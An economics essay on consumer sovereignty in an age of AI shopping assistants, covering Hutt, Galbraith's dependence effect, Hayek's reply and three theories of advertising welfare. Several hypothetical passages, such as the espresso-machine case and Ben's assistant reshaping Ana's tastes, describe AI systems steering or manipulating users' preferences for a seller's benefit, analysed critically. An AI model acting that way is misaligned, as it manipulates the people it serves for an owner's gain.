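# Consumer sovereignty when AI shapes the preferences it serves

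## What consumer sovereignty means and what it assumes

Consumer sovereignty is the idea that consumers' wants determine, and should determine, what an economy produces. Economists use it to describe how competitive markets work and as a standard for judging any economy, including a planned one. Both uses assume that people's wants come first and producers respond to them. The idea is harder to defend when the firms that respond to a want also helped form it. Critics of advertising raised this difficulty early in the twentieth century. AI systems that recommend, converse and buy raise it again, because one system can observe a person's wants, influence those wants and sell to that person.

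In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a shopping assistant for a cheap coffee grinder and buys one of the three it suggests. The system predicts from this purchase that she will spend more on coffee, and over the following weeks it shows her single-farm beans, a scale, and brewing videos. By spring she wants a $700 espresso machine. Nobody has lied to her, she enjoys the coffee, and a factory makes one more machine because she ordered it. We can't tell from her order history whether the factory responded to a want of her own or whether the assistant's owner brought about both the want and the order.

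Products of roughly this kind exist. *AI ਸ਼ਾਪਿੰਗ ਏਜੰਟਸ ਦੀ ਐਂਟਰੀ* (Punjabi Jagran, 2026), an Indian newspaper report, describes agents that take a user's needs and spending limit, find the goods, fill the cart and can pay. Shoppers reject about six in ten of the products that AI assistants suggest, according to research reported in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). Most check a recommendation before buying, according to *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026). But both findings concern single suggestions, and the woman with the grinder could have turned down most of what she saw and still ended up wanting the machine.

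### Hutt's term and the three claims inside it

William Harold Hutt, an economist who taught commerce at the University of Cape Town, named the idea in *Economists and the Public* (1936). Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty* traces the idea itself further back. Adam Smith had called consumption the sole end of production, and in 1905 the American economist Frank Fetter compared the market to a democracy in which every penny carries a vote. Hutt's definition is political. The consumer is sovereign when, as a citizen, he has not handed over to the state the power he exercises by demanding goods or declining to demand them. The reviewer for *The Economic Journal* wrote that he could not understand the term. Hutt put it more plainly elsewhere in the same chapter: "As a 'consumer', each directs. As a 'producer', each obeys" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's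 *Quotation of the Day*, 2016).

The phrase now covers three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

- The causal claim: consumers' wants cause production to take the form it does.
- The welfare claim: satisfying those wants is good for the people who have them.
- The authority claim: people are entitled to decide what the economy makes for them, whether or not they decide well.

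In his encyclopedia article *Consumer Sovereignty*, the economist Jerome Rothenberg distinguishes producing what people want from letting them choose in a market. A planning office could find out people's wants by questionnaire and produce accordingly, so that they got what they wanted without any market choice. An authority could also set the production goals itself and let people trade the output freely.

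Hutt cared mostly about authority. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, finds that he paid only passing attention to welfare or efficiency and defended consumers' power chiefly because it promoted political and social stability. Desmarais-Tremblay puts more weight on liberty and tolerance. On either reading, Hutt's argument does not require people's wants to originate with them. He granted that other people and groups mould our tastes, "deliberately (or incidentally)", and he doubted that persuasive advertising did society much good, but he still held that a free society has to tolerate tastes it disapproves of.

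Shaped wants weaken the causal claim because the consumer's choice then has an earlier cause. In *Critical Reflections on the Marketing Concept and Consumer Sovereignty*, Tadajewski describes how the economist Thorstein Veblen reversed the usual order. In his account, firms start by seeking profit, shape demand through advertising and branding, and then satisfy the demand they have shaped. The espresso machine still gets made because someone ordered it, but a full explanation of the order has to include the seller's plans. How much this matters depends on how far sellers can change what people want. J. K. Galbraith, who called producers' creation of wants the dependence effect, and his critic Friedrich Hayek disagreed about this. The recent argument about gradual disempowerment goes further, raising the question of whether production would stay tied to human interests at all in an economy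 that AI systems largely run.

The welfare claim depends on whether a person's wants are a good guide to her interests. Rothenberg compares the consumer to someone shooting at a target. Informative advertising moves her arrow closer to what she already wanted, while persuasive advertising may move the target. He reasons that if outsiders can move targets easily, it might be more efficient to make whatever is cheap and then persuade people to want it, which leaves little justification for organising production around their exact wishes. Not every acquired want is bad, since people who learn to love classical music usually had help, but such influence weakens the usual reason for presuming that satisfying a want benefits the person. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, trace that reason to a rhetorical question from classical liberalism: if individuals are not the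 best judges of their own needs, who is? The question is a strong reply to a planner who proposes to overrule the consumer, but a weaker one when a seller has already influenced her judgement.

The authority claim can hold even when consumers are heavily influenced. Frederic Benham wrote in his 1938 textbook that a monarch may take advice and cajoling even from his slaves and "remains a monarch none the less". That is fair as long as the monarch can weigh the advice and dismiss the adviser, but it is much less convincing if one courtier decides which petitions reach him. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes tests of this kind for economies with very capable AI: whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their own ends. An app could fail those tests and still benefit its user. If it secretly played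 on a smoker's insecurities until he lost the wish to smoke, he would be healthier, but someone else would have made the decision. Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, bases his version of consumer sovereignty on the moral value of opportunity and responsibility, without assuming that people's preferences are coherent.

### From wants to demand

A preference is a person's ranking of options, as distinct from their beliefs about those options. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) gives the example of taking an aspirin. He takes it because he dislikes pain, believes that aspirin relieves pain, and believes that the pill in his hand is aspirin. If he lost either belief, he would stop taking the pill, though he would dislike pain as much as before.

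Economists can't observe a ranking directly, so they usually infer it from choices and call the result a revealed preference. A shopper who buys tea when coffee costs the same reveals that she ranks tea higher, provided she knew about the coffee and noticed it. Demand is the quantity people will buy at each price. It depends on their incomes as well as their rankings, so wants that people can't pay for have no effect on a market. Purchases can also affect markets in ways buyers don't realise. Rothenberg's example is television viewers who think they vote for programmes by watching them, while the sponsors respond to purchases of the products they advertise.

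### What the first welfare theorem takes as given

A state of the economy is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off, by their own preferences, without someone else becoming worse off. By the first welfare theorem, competitive markets reach such a state if every relevant good has a market, buyers and sellers take prices as given, no one's actions affect others except through prices, and people always prefer some bundle of goods slightly different from the one they have.

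To prove this, suppose that in an economy that only trades existing goods, some other division of the goods would make one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, the new bundle of the person who gains must cost more than she had to spend, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as the old one, because a cheaper bundle that was just as good would have left money over for something better. The new division therefore costs more in total than the old one. But both divisions consist of the same goods at the same prices, so their totals must be equal, and no such division can exist.

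The step "otherwise she would have bought it" relies on the consumer's preferences. The same ranking that led to her purchase also determines whether the proof counts her as better or worse off. Economists call such preferences exogenous, meaning that they come from outside the model and stay fixed while people trade.

Suppose Ana owns ten bags of coffee, Ben owns ten boxes of tea, and both value a bag of coffee at two boxes of tea. Suppose also that there are thousands of people like each of them, so that no one can set the price, as the theorem requires. Coffee then trades at two boxes of tea a bag. Nobody gains by swapping at that price, so Ana can keep her coffee and Ben his tea. This allocation is Pareto efficient because any change that made Ana better off would make Ben worse off.

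Now suppose Ben owns the assistant that gives Ana suggestions, and it shifts her taste until she values one box of tea as much as two bags of coffee. Ben's taste doesn't change. They exchange everything at a price of one bag for one box. This outcome is also Pareto efficient, because each of them now holds all of the good they value more. In the table, each unit of a person's favoured good counts for two points and each unit of the other good counts for one.

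| | Keeping the original goods | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, by her first ranking | 20 | 10 |
| Ana, by her later ranking | 10 | 20 |
| Ben, by his only ranking | 10 | 20 |

The numbers can be compared only within a row. The exchange halves the value of what Ana has under her original ranking and doubles it under her final one. The theorem applies to both outcomes, each judged by the wants people held at the time, but it does not cover how they came to hold them. Ben gained under a ranking that never changed. He could have used almost five of his ten new bags of coffee to change Ana's taste and still come out ahead.

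Choosing between Ana's two rankings therefore requires a standard from outside the theorem. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, tries to build such a standard into the theorem. In his model, a person's welfare depends on the conditions under which she chose as well as on what she got, and satisfying an induced preference is not equivalent to satisfying one she formed herself. Markets then reach an efficient result only if the economy prices, governs or holds fixed the ways one party can manipulate another. But Perrier assumes the difference in value between induced and self-formed preferences, so someone who thinks Ana is simply happier with tea has no reason yet to accept it.

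### Steering and preference shaping

Preferences are endogenous when they depend on the economic system they are used to judge. The opposite assumption goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to consider men as if they had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown. Bowles argues that if institutions affect preferences, economists must allow for that effect to predict a new policy's effects or evaluate it coherently. He describes an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke in which less than four hours of assigned tasks shifted people's attitudes on matters that seemed to have little to do with the tasks. He concedes that little of the evidence for the wider influence of markets would convince a confirmed sceptic. Preferences can be endogenous without anyone manipulating them. In the model of *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, for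 example, people's attitudes to risk form through their exposure to market risks.

A person may start buying something different because their beliefs, attention, tastes or habits have changed. A father who reads that a child's car seat failed a crash test buys another make because his belief about the seat has changed, though he wants his child to be safe as much as before. When a man needs batteries, an AI assistant's list directs his attention to the top brand, and he buys it without seeing the cheaper one he would have chosen. A woman's taste changes when her grocery app keeps adding blue cheese to her basket and she comes to like a food that used to disgust her. Someone who has accepted the dessert that a delivery app offers every evening keeps ordering it out of habit after they stop enjoying it.

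Bowles distinguishes a changed preference from changed behaviour. A preference also explains what people do in settings other than the one that produced it. By this test, the man's preference has not changed, because he buys the cheaper battery when he sees both brands side by side in a corner shop. The woman's has, because she now orders blue cheese in restaurants. The dessert habit is a harder case. It may lapse as soon as the person spends an evening without the app, but Bowles counts habits as preferences.

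Steering means changing which option a person picks, whether or not their wants change. Preference shaping means changing what a person wants by means other than giving accurate information. The list of batteries steers without shaping preferences. The blue cheese example is preference shaping, and it is also steering once she starts buying the cheese for herself. The crash test report, if accurate, steers the father without shaping his preferences. A false report would deceive him about the seat but wouldn't change his wish for a safe child. Sales records can't be used to tell these cases apart, because purchases could rise after a recommendation in any of them.

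The distinction matters for welfare because people who are steered keep their old ranking, and their purchases can be judged against it. The man with the batteries paid more for something he would have ranked lower, which can be counted as a loss in ordinary welfare economics. Ana's purchases can't be judged this way because her ranking changed along with them. Steering can still do damage on a large scale. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers AI systems that buy on people's behalf and sometimes misjudge what they want, so that prices stop reflecting relative wants. The distortion disappears if markets are large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Mistakes that all favour the same seller, because millions of people use the same assistant, would not average out.

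## Galbraith's claim that producers create wants, and Hayek's reply

The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith made the best-known case that firms create the wants they satisfy. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), he described an America of clean houses and filthy streets, with expensive televisions and poor schools. He thought the country favoured private goods partly because economists had taught it that more output always meant more welfare. Friedrich Hayek, an economist and leading defender of free markets, replied in a three-page article in 1961.

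### The argument of *The Affluent Society*

Galbraith began with the economic principle that each further unit of a good gives a person less satisfaction than the one before. An extra loaf means a lot to a hungry family and little to a well-fed one. If this is true of goods in general, a rich country gains less from extra output than a poor one does. In his account, economists avoided this conclusion by assuming that people want each new kind of good as keenly as the last, and by refusing to compare one person's satisfactions at different times. On this view, nobody can prove that cable television does less for a man than repairing his leaky roof once did, because he has changed in the meantime.

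Galbraith admitted that he couldn't refute this. He attacked a different assumption, that wants originate with the consumer and economists can take them as given. His argument has four steps:

1. Output is urgent only if the wants it satisfies are urgent, and a want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it. Above all, it must not come from the process of producing the goods that satisfy it.
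2. In a rich society, production creates wants passively, through emulation, because people want what they see others enjoying.
3. Producers also create wants actively, through advertising and salesmanship.
4. The fact that extra output satisfies wants is therefore weak evidence that it makes people better off.

Galbraith illustrated the first step with demons. Suppose demons attacked a man every morning and filled him with a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. It would be sensible to find him both. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith objected to defending production by pointing to wants that production had created. Economists who did this reminded him of a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds and won't notice that the town doctor is knocking down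 pedestrians to keep the beds full. He did not object to odd or trivial wants, and he thought a society could have good reason to satisfy even wants with immoral origins.

Suppose a man rates his life with his old car at 50 out of 100. A sales campaign makes him ashamed of the car, and his rating falls to 40. He buys a new one, and his rating returns to 50. His neighbour, who was never ashamed of her old car, buys the same model and enjoys driving it, and her rating rises from 50 to 60. The dealer records two identical sales. If most sales are like the man's, output can grow for years, using up labour and steel, without making most buyers better off.

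For the second step, Galbraith relied on other economists' accounts of how wants can grow without anyone planning it. John Maynard Keynes had distinguished needs people feel regardless of what their neighbours have from needs whose satisfaction makes them feel superior to their neighbours. The second kind may be insatiable, since the general level keeps rising. James Duesenberry, a theorist of consumer behaviour, had argued that where a society prizes a rising standard of living, the desire for better goods can become stronger than the needs they are supposed to meet.

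Galbraith's evidence for the third step was mostly the amount spent on advertising, about $110 billion in the United States in 1987 according to a later edition. He granted that not all of this went on creating wants. Firms that spend this much must expect advertising to pay, but it could pay by informing people or by taking customers from a rival. Galbraith also argued that if persuasion can produce a want, the want can't be very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. That doesn't follow, because many parents fitted smoke alarms only because a campaign pressed them to, and the alarms still matter a great deal.

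Galbraith used the term "dependence effect" for the way wants depend on the process that satisfies them. His cautious conclusion is that economists can no longer assume that welfare is higher when output is higher: "It may be the same." His bolder one is that much of what a rich country produces would have no buyers without advertising, so its utility, leaving advertising aside, is zero. Even if this is true of people whom nobody has persuaded, it doesn't show how much the goods benefit people who now want them.

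### The revised sequence

Nine years later, Galbraith (1967), in *The New Industrial State*, explained why large firms would need to manage demand. Developing a new car takes years and a great deal of capital, so a company can't leave its sales to chance and plans the demand along with the product and the price. In what he called the accepted sequence, instructions run from the consumer to the market to the producer. In what he called the revised sequence, the firm decides what to make and then shapes consumers' attitudes and purchases.

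Advertising is only part of this work. Designers also add features, and companies change models and packaging, to give the sales staff something to talk about. Galbraith illustrated the effect with the textbook account of a household budget. In that account, a woman who would get more from another dollar spent on her house than on her car moves money from the car to the house until another dollar would bring her as much from either. But General Motors can also close the gap by making her want the car more. *The Affluent Society* mainly attacked the welfare claim for consumer sovereignty, and with the revised sequence Galbraith attacked the causal claim as well.

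Galbraith limited the claim in several ways. The accepted sequence still held outside the large corporations, and even their customers could refuse to be persuaded, so the two sequences existed side by side "in the manner of a reversible chemical reaction". The management of demand worked on consumers as a mass, and any determined individual could opt out. It also sometimes failed. Critics often cited the Edsel, a heavily promoted Ford that the public declined to buy. Galbraith replied that the Edsel proved only that the planning of demand was imperfect, and that it was famous because such failures were so rare. He didn't count the failures, though, so it is hard to know how many would have changed his mind.

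Galbraith applied the revised sequence to regulation. Companies had resisted rules on dangerous cars and drugs in the name of the consumer's free choice. He argued that if sellers manage that choice anyway, the case for leaving the consumer free from government interference "evaporates", and only the seller's right to manage her remains. This conclusion is too quick, because a person under a seller's influence may still have a right to decide for herself, as Hutt believed, and it takes a separate argument to show that a regulator would decide better.

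### Hayek's reply

In *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'*, Hayek (1961) accepted that society forms most of our wants. He thought the innate ones are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing other people enjoy things. Hutt had already granted this and, according to Fellner and Spash (2014) in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought*, also thought that people act largely out of habit. Hayek objected to the inference that learned wants are unimportant. He wrote that if a desire doesn't matter because it isn't innate, then the whole cultural achievement of man doesn't matter either.

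Hayek's main example was literature. Nobody felt a need for novels before anyone had written one, and his own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow did not originate with him. Schools try to instil such a taste in children and even employ writers to help. Producing literature creates the want it satisfies, as Galbraith described. Hayek thought it absurd to conclude, as Galbraith's reasoning implied, that literature could not be defended as satisfying a want.

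Hayek treated emulation more briefly. He thought Keynes's two classes of need were extremes, and that most of the goods of civilised life belong to neither. People want these goods for the feelings they produce, but know of them only through other people. Some people spend for show, and Hayek remembered Europeans who went short of food so that they could dress respectably. They may have been foolish, but they plainly did not have more income than they could use well. He made the point because Galbraith wanted to shift resources from private goods to public services, which Hayek took to mean coercing people into spending their incomes on purposes Galbraith approved of.

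Hayek also objected to Galbraith's description of wants as the "fruits" of production and dependent on it. He complained that this wording implies, without quite saying, that producers determine what people want. Every producer would like to do that, Hayek argued, but each is working against all the others, and consumers also learn from their neighbours and from much else around them. The "joint but uncoordinated efforts" of producers are one part of the environment in which tastes form, and the consumer can still choose among their offers. Hayek added that even if each consumer were exposed to only one producer, the example of other people would soon outweigh the pressure. This last argument is less convincing, since those people might be under pressure from the same producer.

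Hayek conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity", but he thought that no producer could. Part of the dispute is therefore a question of fact, which researchers can study by measuring how far particular sellers change particular wants, as later work on advertising tries to do. It is also a question of degree, because a company that turns three viewers in a hundred into lifelong customers may make a fortune without determining anyone's wants in Hayek's sense.

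Hayek's reply defeats the first step of Galbraith's argument, because a want can come from the very process that satisfies it and still be one of the best things in a person's life. The reply is weaker against Galbraith's cautious conclusion that we can't assume welfare rises with output, which can hold even if some learned wants are important. Hayek's example persuades partly because most readers already think well of Jane Austen. The same logic would apply to a taste for chewing tobacco, but fewer readers would have felt that Galbraith had said something absurd.

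*The New Industrial State* also contains a possible answer to the point about rivalry. Galbraith thought that detergent makers who advertised against one another together drew spending towards their products, whereas economists tend to see such contests as a wasteful stalemate. He also thought that advertising as a whole taught people from morning to night that goods matter. Even a carmaker with no competitors would have to stimulate demand, because people could travel another way or spend their money on something else. So a shopper may be free to choose between two detergents while both makers, and every other advertiser, push her towards buying more and working longer to pay for it. This reply is coherent, but Galbraith never showed how large the combined effect was.

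### Novels, fashions and cravings

The two positions are easier to judge on particular wants. A girl of fourteen, for example, might read nothing until a teacher gets her to love novels. Galbraith's first step gives the wrong answer here, since she would not have wanted novels if nobody had produced and promoted them. But the case is also awkward for Hayek, because the teacher deliberately set out to change what she wanted, had her in a classroom for a year, and faced less competition than any advertiser does. A school can come closer to determining a want than most companies can, and hardly anyone objects. It seems to matter more that the teacher earns nothing from the books the girl buys at thirty, that she can read authors he dislikes, and that reading makes her a better judge of what to read next.

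Suppose that wide jeans replace narrow ones over a couple of years. Hayek is right about the cause, since no company decided on the change, several labels lost money backing a different cut, and people mostly copied one another. But this is the passive form of the dependence effect, which doesn't require any producer to determine wants, so Hayek's concession doesn't address it. A man whose narrow jeans now look dated may buy a wide pair only to get back to where he stood before, like the man with the car. If everyone in his office does the same, they have all spent money and none of them looks any smarter compared with the rest. But some of them will enjoy the change, and for them the purchase is a gain.

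A craving designed into a product comes closest to what Hayek conceded. A snack company might test a hundred recipes on volunteers and sell the one they find hardest to stop eating. It would then be a single producer deliberately creating a want for its own product. Competition may not help much, because rival companies can run the same tests and will lose sales if they don't. The buyer still chooses freely the first time, and many people will eat one packet and forget about it. Those who can't forget about it still have the choice among brands that Hayek relied on, but only among products designed to cause cravings.

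This case is also a problem for Galbraith, who thought that wants created by producers could not be urgent. Someone halfway through the packet no more needs reminding that they want the rest than a hungry man needs reminding that he wants food. A seller can therefore create an urgent want, and the urgency of such a want doesn't show that satisfying it does the person any good.

### Rothbard and other critics

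Murray Rothbard, an American economist of the same free-market Austrian school as Hayek, attacked Galbraith more harshly in *Man, Economy, and State* (1962), in the section *Professor Galbraith and the Sin of Affluence*. He argued that advertising can't create a want, because each person has to adopt for himself the ideas on which he acts. He also joked that if advertising did determine people's behaviour, Galbraith could not have escaped it to write a book denouncing it. Galbraith's later remark about the mass of consumers is a fair answer, since a campaign can sway one person in twenty and leave the other nineteen free to criticise it. Rothbard's first argument doesn't rule out influence either, because people also adopt for themselves the ideas that a skilful salesman gives them.

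Rothbard's point about cost is better. He argued that a company has little reason to invent a want when it could serve one that people already have. If consumers dislike scrubbing, it is cheaper to sell them a cleanser that needs no rubbing than to convince them that cleanser ought to be blue. He took the growth of market research as confirmation, because companies that could create wants at will would have no reason to investigate them. But a company might also use research to find out which appeals work on which people. The argument from cost would also weaken if AI made persuasion cheap, because a seller who can change tastes cheaply has less reason to look for the tastes people already have.

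Rothbard also pointed out that buyers test advertising by using the product, so a cleanser that still needs scrubbing will not sell for long. Using the cleanser is a good way to check claims about it, but a buyer can't learn from this whether she ought to care so much about a spotless sink. Rothbard foresaw the objection and ridiculed it, saying that Galbraith would have to blame advertisers for people's dislike of scrubbing as well. His stronger complaint was that Galbraith gave no standard for telling created wants from legitimate ones. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse later tried to supply one with his distinction between true and false needs. Rothbard also thought Galbraith was inconsistent, because he worried about commercials while ignoring government propaganda and proposing to improve the public's tastes through state education.

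Other critics have focused on the evidence. Milton Friedman's lecture *From Galbraith to Economic Freedom* (1977) criticizes Galbraith's work as a whole. According to a summary by its publisher, the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, no scientific study had validated Galbraith's analysis, and it had yielded no predictions that anyone had tested and confirmed. David Henderson, in Econlib's biography of Galbraith, offers General Motors as a counterexample. The company had about half of the American car market when Galbraith chose it as his model of a powerful corporation, but its share had fallen by more than half by 2005.

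The decline of General Motors supports Hayek's view that no single producer can keep control of consumers' wants while rivals compete for the same customers. It provides little evidence about the combined effect of all the carmakers, because most of the customers General Motors lost bought cars from other companies. Galbraith's son James, also an economist, makes a similar point in his 2007 foreword to *The New Industrial State*, where he describes Japanese success in America as one planning system moving onto the territory of another. That reading is reasonable, but Friedman's complaint about predictions has some force if the theory fits both a planner's victory and a planner's defeat.

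*The Dependence Effect, Consumption and Happiness* (Dutt, 2008) includes among the standard criticisms of Galbraith's claim that firms can't create wants without the consumer's consent, and that satisfying a want may make a person better off even if someone else created it. Evidence about persuasion bears mainly on the first criticism. Even if researchers showed that a company could give anyone a taste for anything, they would still have to explain why satisfying that taste left some of those people worse off.

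### Chirat on behavioural advertising

*Consumer Sovereignty in the Digital Society* (2024), by the French economist Alexandre Chirat, is the most direct attempt to update Galbraith. Chirat argues that online behavioural advertising, which is based on records of what each person does online, such as pages visited and purchases made, strengthens both the dependence effect and the revised sequence. He regards an economy dominated by digital platforms as a mature form of Galbraith's new industrial state. One important difference, according to his 2022 working paper of the same title, is that platform companies, rather than traditional industrial ones, now largely preside over the allocation of resources.

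There is a good case that the change helps Galbraith. He was writing about television, which showed everyone the same commercial, and a determined viewer could ignore it. A platform can try a different appeal on that viewer the next week and see whether she responds. Hayek's picture of uncoordinated producers also fits less well. Thousands of rival companies still compete for a shopper's money, but they may all reach her through one platform, which selects the advertisements she sees and adjusts its choices based on the results. In the case of the woman who ended up wanting a $700 espresso machine, one assistant chose nearly everything she saw on the subject, and she never had to resist a coffee company.

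But a company that predicts a want has not necessarily created it. If a man searches for cots and then sees advertisements for prams, the platform has probably worked out that he is expecting a child, and Rothbard would call that good service. Better targeting here raises sales without changing what anyone wants, so a platform's profits are poor evidence for the dependence effect. To show that Hayek's condition holds, researchers would have to compare people a system had tried to influence with similar people it had not, and then check whether any difference lasted after the influence stopped. Some experiments with chatbots do the first of these, at least for what people buy.

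## Three theories of advertising and what each says about welfare

An advertisement can raise sales without making buyers better off. Whether they benefit depends on why they respond to it, and economists have given three main explanations. In the persuasive view, advertising changes what people want. In the informative view, it helps them find products that suit the wants they already have. In the complementary view, it leaves their tastes alone but adds to what they get from the product, much as popcorn adds to a film. Bagwell's *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003) surveys about a century of research and finds each explanation plausible at some level but none valid in all settings.

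### The persuasive view

In 1928, the economist Braithwaite treated advertising as a "selling cost" that firms pay to rearrange what consumers value. In her account, a successful campaign leads people to buy more of a product than their true preferences would justify, at a price that includes the cost of the campaign. By the standard of their earlier tastes, consumers can gain only if the price falls. She accepted that it might, because a firm that sells more can sometimes produce more cheaply, but a small fall would not make up for the misguided purchases.

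Braithwaite also thought that advertising protected established firms, since a newcomer would probably have to spend more to build a reputation against an existing one. Advertisers claimed that a reputation guaranteed quality, because nobody would spend a fortune promoting a poor article. She replied that firms had built reputations for inferior goods and that buyers could be slow to notice. A reliable shopkeeper also vouches for the quality of what he stocks.

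Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1950 that there is no reason to expect firms to supply the right amount of advertising, because consumers usually get it free with the product and so never show how much of it they would pay for. Advertisements may contain information, but it comes from an interested party, and Kaldor thought most advertisements were mainly persuasive. He looked for a better defence of advertising in its side effects. Large firms can afford more advertising and so grow by taking sales from small ones, which may lower production costs but also gives the remaining firms more power over prices. Kaldor doubted that the savings justified the expense of advertising, though he agreed that theory alone could not settle the question.

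The persuasive view predicts that advertising raises prices, because customers attached to a brand are less likely to leave when its price rises. On this view, advertising is mostly bad for welfare. Galbraith's claim that producers create wants belongs to this tradition, but Braithwaite and Kaldor gave more attention to competition and cost. William Comanor and Thomas Wilson later found that, across 41 American consumer-goods industries, profits were higher where firms spent more of their revenue on advertising. Bagwell points out that the causation could run the other way, since a firm that makes a large profit on each sale has more reason to advertise.

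### The informative view

In 1961 the Chicago economist George Stigler explained why shops can charge different prices for the same product. Finding the lowest price takes time, so many customers don't look for it. Advertising shortens the search, so customers leave expensive sellers more readily and prices fall. In this view advertising corrects a market fault, and it can also help a new firm get started by making its product known.

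But much advertising mentions no price and few facts, and Phillip Nelson tried to explain how it could still be informative. He distinguished goods that people can judge before buying, such as a chair, from goods they can judge only by using them, such as a tin of soup. An advertisement can't prove that a soup is good, but Nelson thought shoppers could learn something from the company's decision to pay for one. An efficient firm gains more from an extra customer than an inefficient one, so it has more reason to advertise. Firms also aim their advertisements at the people most likely to enjoy the product, and reminding past customers of a soup is most profitable if they liked it.

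Nelson's argument applies even if shoppers simply buy what they see advertised, without working any of this out. The firms with the best offers gain most from advertising, so the habit serves shoppers well. Richard Schmalensee identified a weakness in this argument. A poor product may be cheap to make, so its maker could earn more from each extra sale than a better firm and advertise more heavily.

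Evidence on beer fits the informative view. In American states that restricted price advertising, large national brewers gained market share from smaller ones, which suggests the restrictions protected the firms people already knew. But firms can advertise too much even when their advertisements are truthful. *Informative Advertising in Concentrated, Differentiated Markets* (Hamilton, 2004) models two firms whose advertisements only inform people about their products. Some advertisements bring in new customers or help existing ones find a brand they prefer. Others move customers from one firm to the other, and the firm that gains them ignores its rival's loss. When the brands differ enough, this last effect outweighs the others and the firms advertise too much.

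### The complementary view

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, also at Chicago, rejected the idea that an advertisement must either inform people or change their tastes. In their 1993 paper, *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, a person's satisfaction is a fixed function of how much of the product she consumes, how much advertising she sees for it, and everything else she buys. The main assumption is that another unit of the product is worth more to her when she has seen more of the advertising. A pair of shoes may give a teenager more pleasure after an advertisement has linked them with a basketball star, even if he has learned nothing about the shoes and his underlying tastes haven't changed.

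The theory makes no general prediction about prices, though advertising that gives a product prestige will often raise them. If people like the advertising and it does not raise the price, a monopolist will supply less of it than would be best for welfare, because the monopolist can't charge customers for all the extra pleasure the advertising gives them.

An advertisement can raise demand for a product while making people feel worse, for example by arousing envy or guilt towards their children. Becker and Murphy call an advertisement a good if people would pay to see it and a bad if they would have to be paid to see it. They think most advertisements on television and radio are bads, and that broadcasters offer entertaining programmes to compensate audiences for them. Murphy and Palacios-Huerta later developed this idea into a dynamic theory of broadcasting in *A Theory of Bundling Advertisements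 in Media Markets* (2016). In *Accounting for Tastes*, a Chicago Booth article on their work, Becker and Murphy compare such advertisements to divorce or unemployment, which make people unhappy and also lead them to drink more.

John Quiggin's *Becker and Murphy on advertising* (2006) concludes that the model mostly supports Galbraith. An advertisement that makes a man discontented with his old car complements a new car just as well as an advertisement that makes the new car more fun to drive. Quiggin accepts Becker and Murphy's test and uses it to judge billboards an unmitigated bad, since nobody pays to look at them and their owners offer passers-by nothing in return. The theory works best for advertisements that people knowingly accept as part of a bargain. It also assumes that consumers understand their own tastes and how those tastes may change, which few people do.

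### One campaign, judged three ways

Suppose a company is the only seller of a product that costs $2 a unit to make. Demand is P = 10 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units people buy. The company earns the most by selling four units at $6, for a profit of $16. It then spends $5 on advertising, which raises demand to P = 12 − Q, so people will pay $2 more per unit for any quantity. The company now sells five units at $7, and its profit after paying for the advertising is $20.

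Economists judge the result by the total surplus, which is the company's profit plus the consumer surplus. The consumer surplus is the difference between what the goods are worth to their buyers and what the buyers pay. Before the campaign, the buyers paid $24 for four units worth $32 to them, so their surplus was $8. Adding the company's profit of $16 gives a total surplus of $24.

After the campaign, buyers pay $35 for five units. By their old tastes, the units are worth $37.50, which leaves a consumer surplus of $2.50 and a total surplus of $22.50. By their new tastes, the units are worth $47.50, so the consumer surplus is $12.50 and the total surplus is $32.50. But by the new tastes, the four units people bought before the campaign would also be worth more, at $40, and the total surplus before the campaign would have been $32.

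| What the campaign does | Total surplus before | Total surplus after | Change | Campaign cost at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes tastes, with the old tastes as the standard | $24 | $22.50 | −$1.50 | $3.50 |
| Shows buyers what the product was always worth | $32 | $32.50 | +$0.50 | $5.50 |
| Makes the product more enjoyable | $24 | $32.50 | +$8.50 | $13.50 |

In the textbook chapter *Advertising and Welfare*, Tremblay and Tremblay (2012) assign these standards to the theories in much the same way. If an advertisement merely persuades, they count a person's old tastes as the true ones. If an advertisement truthfully tells people that broccoli is healthy, the new tastes better measure how much they benefited even from the broccoli they ate before, because it was already good for them. An analyst who has only prices, sales and profits can't tell which kind of advertisement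 it was, and so can't tell which row of the table applies.

In *Advertising and Welfare* (1976; journal version 1978), Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman looked for a conclusion that would hold whether welfare was judged by consumers' tastes before advertising or after it. They compared the value of the goods before and after a campaign, once using the old tastes for both and once using the new tastes for both. They found that a monopolist whose advertising raises its price advertises too much by either standard.

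The reason is that part of the company's gain comes from its customers paying more for what they would have bought anyway. In the example, the company collects an extra $4 by charging $1 more for each of the four units it would have sold without the campaign. It would therefore run the campaign at any cost below $9. At a cost of $8, its profit would still rise by $1, but total surplus would fall by $4.50 measured by the old tastes and by $2.50 measured by the new.

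Dixit and Norman's general argument concerns small changes in advertising. When a company advertises slightly more, tastes change only slightly, so judging the effect on welfare by the old tastes or the new ones gives almost the same answer. The change in total surplus is then roughly the change in profit minus the price rise on the units people were already buying. A company that has chosen its most profitable amount of advertising would therefore lose almost no profit by cutting back slightly, and its customers would pay less. The argument depends on advertising raising the price, and Bagwell finds mixed evidence for that in markets with several firms.

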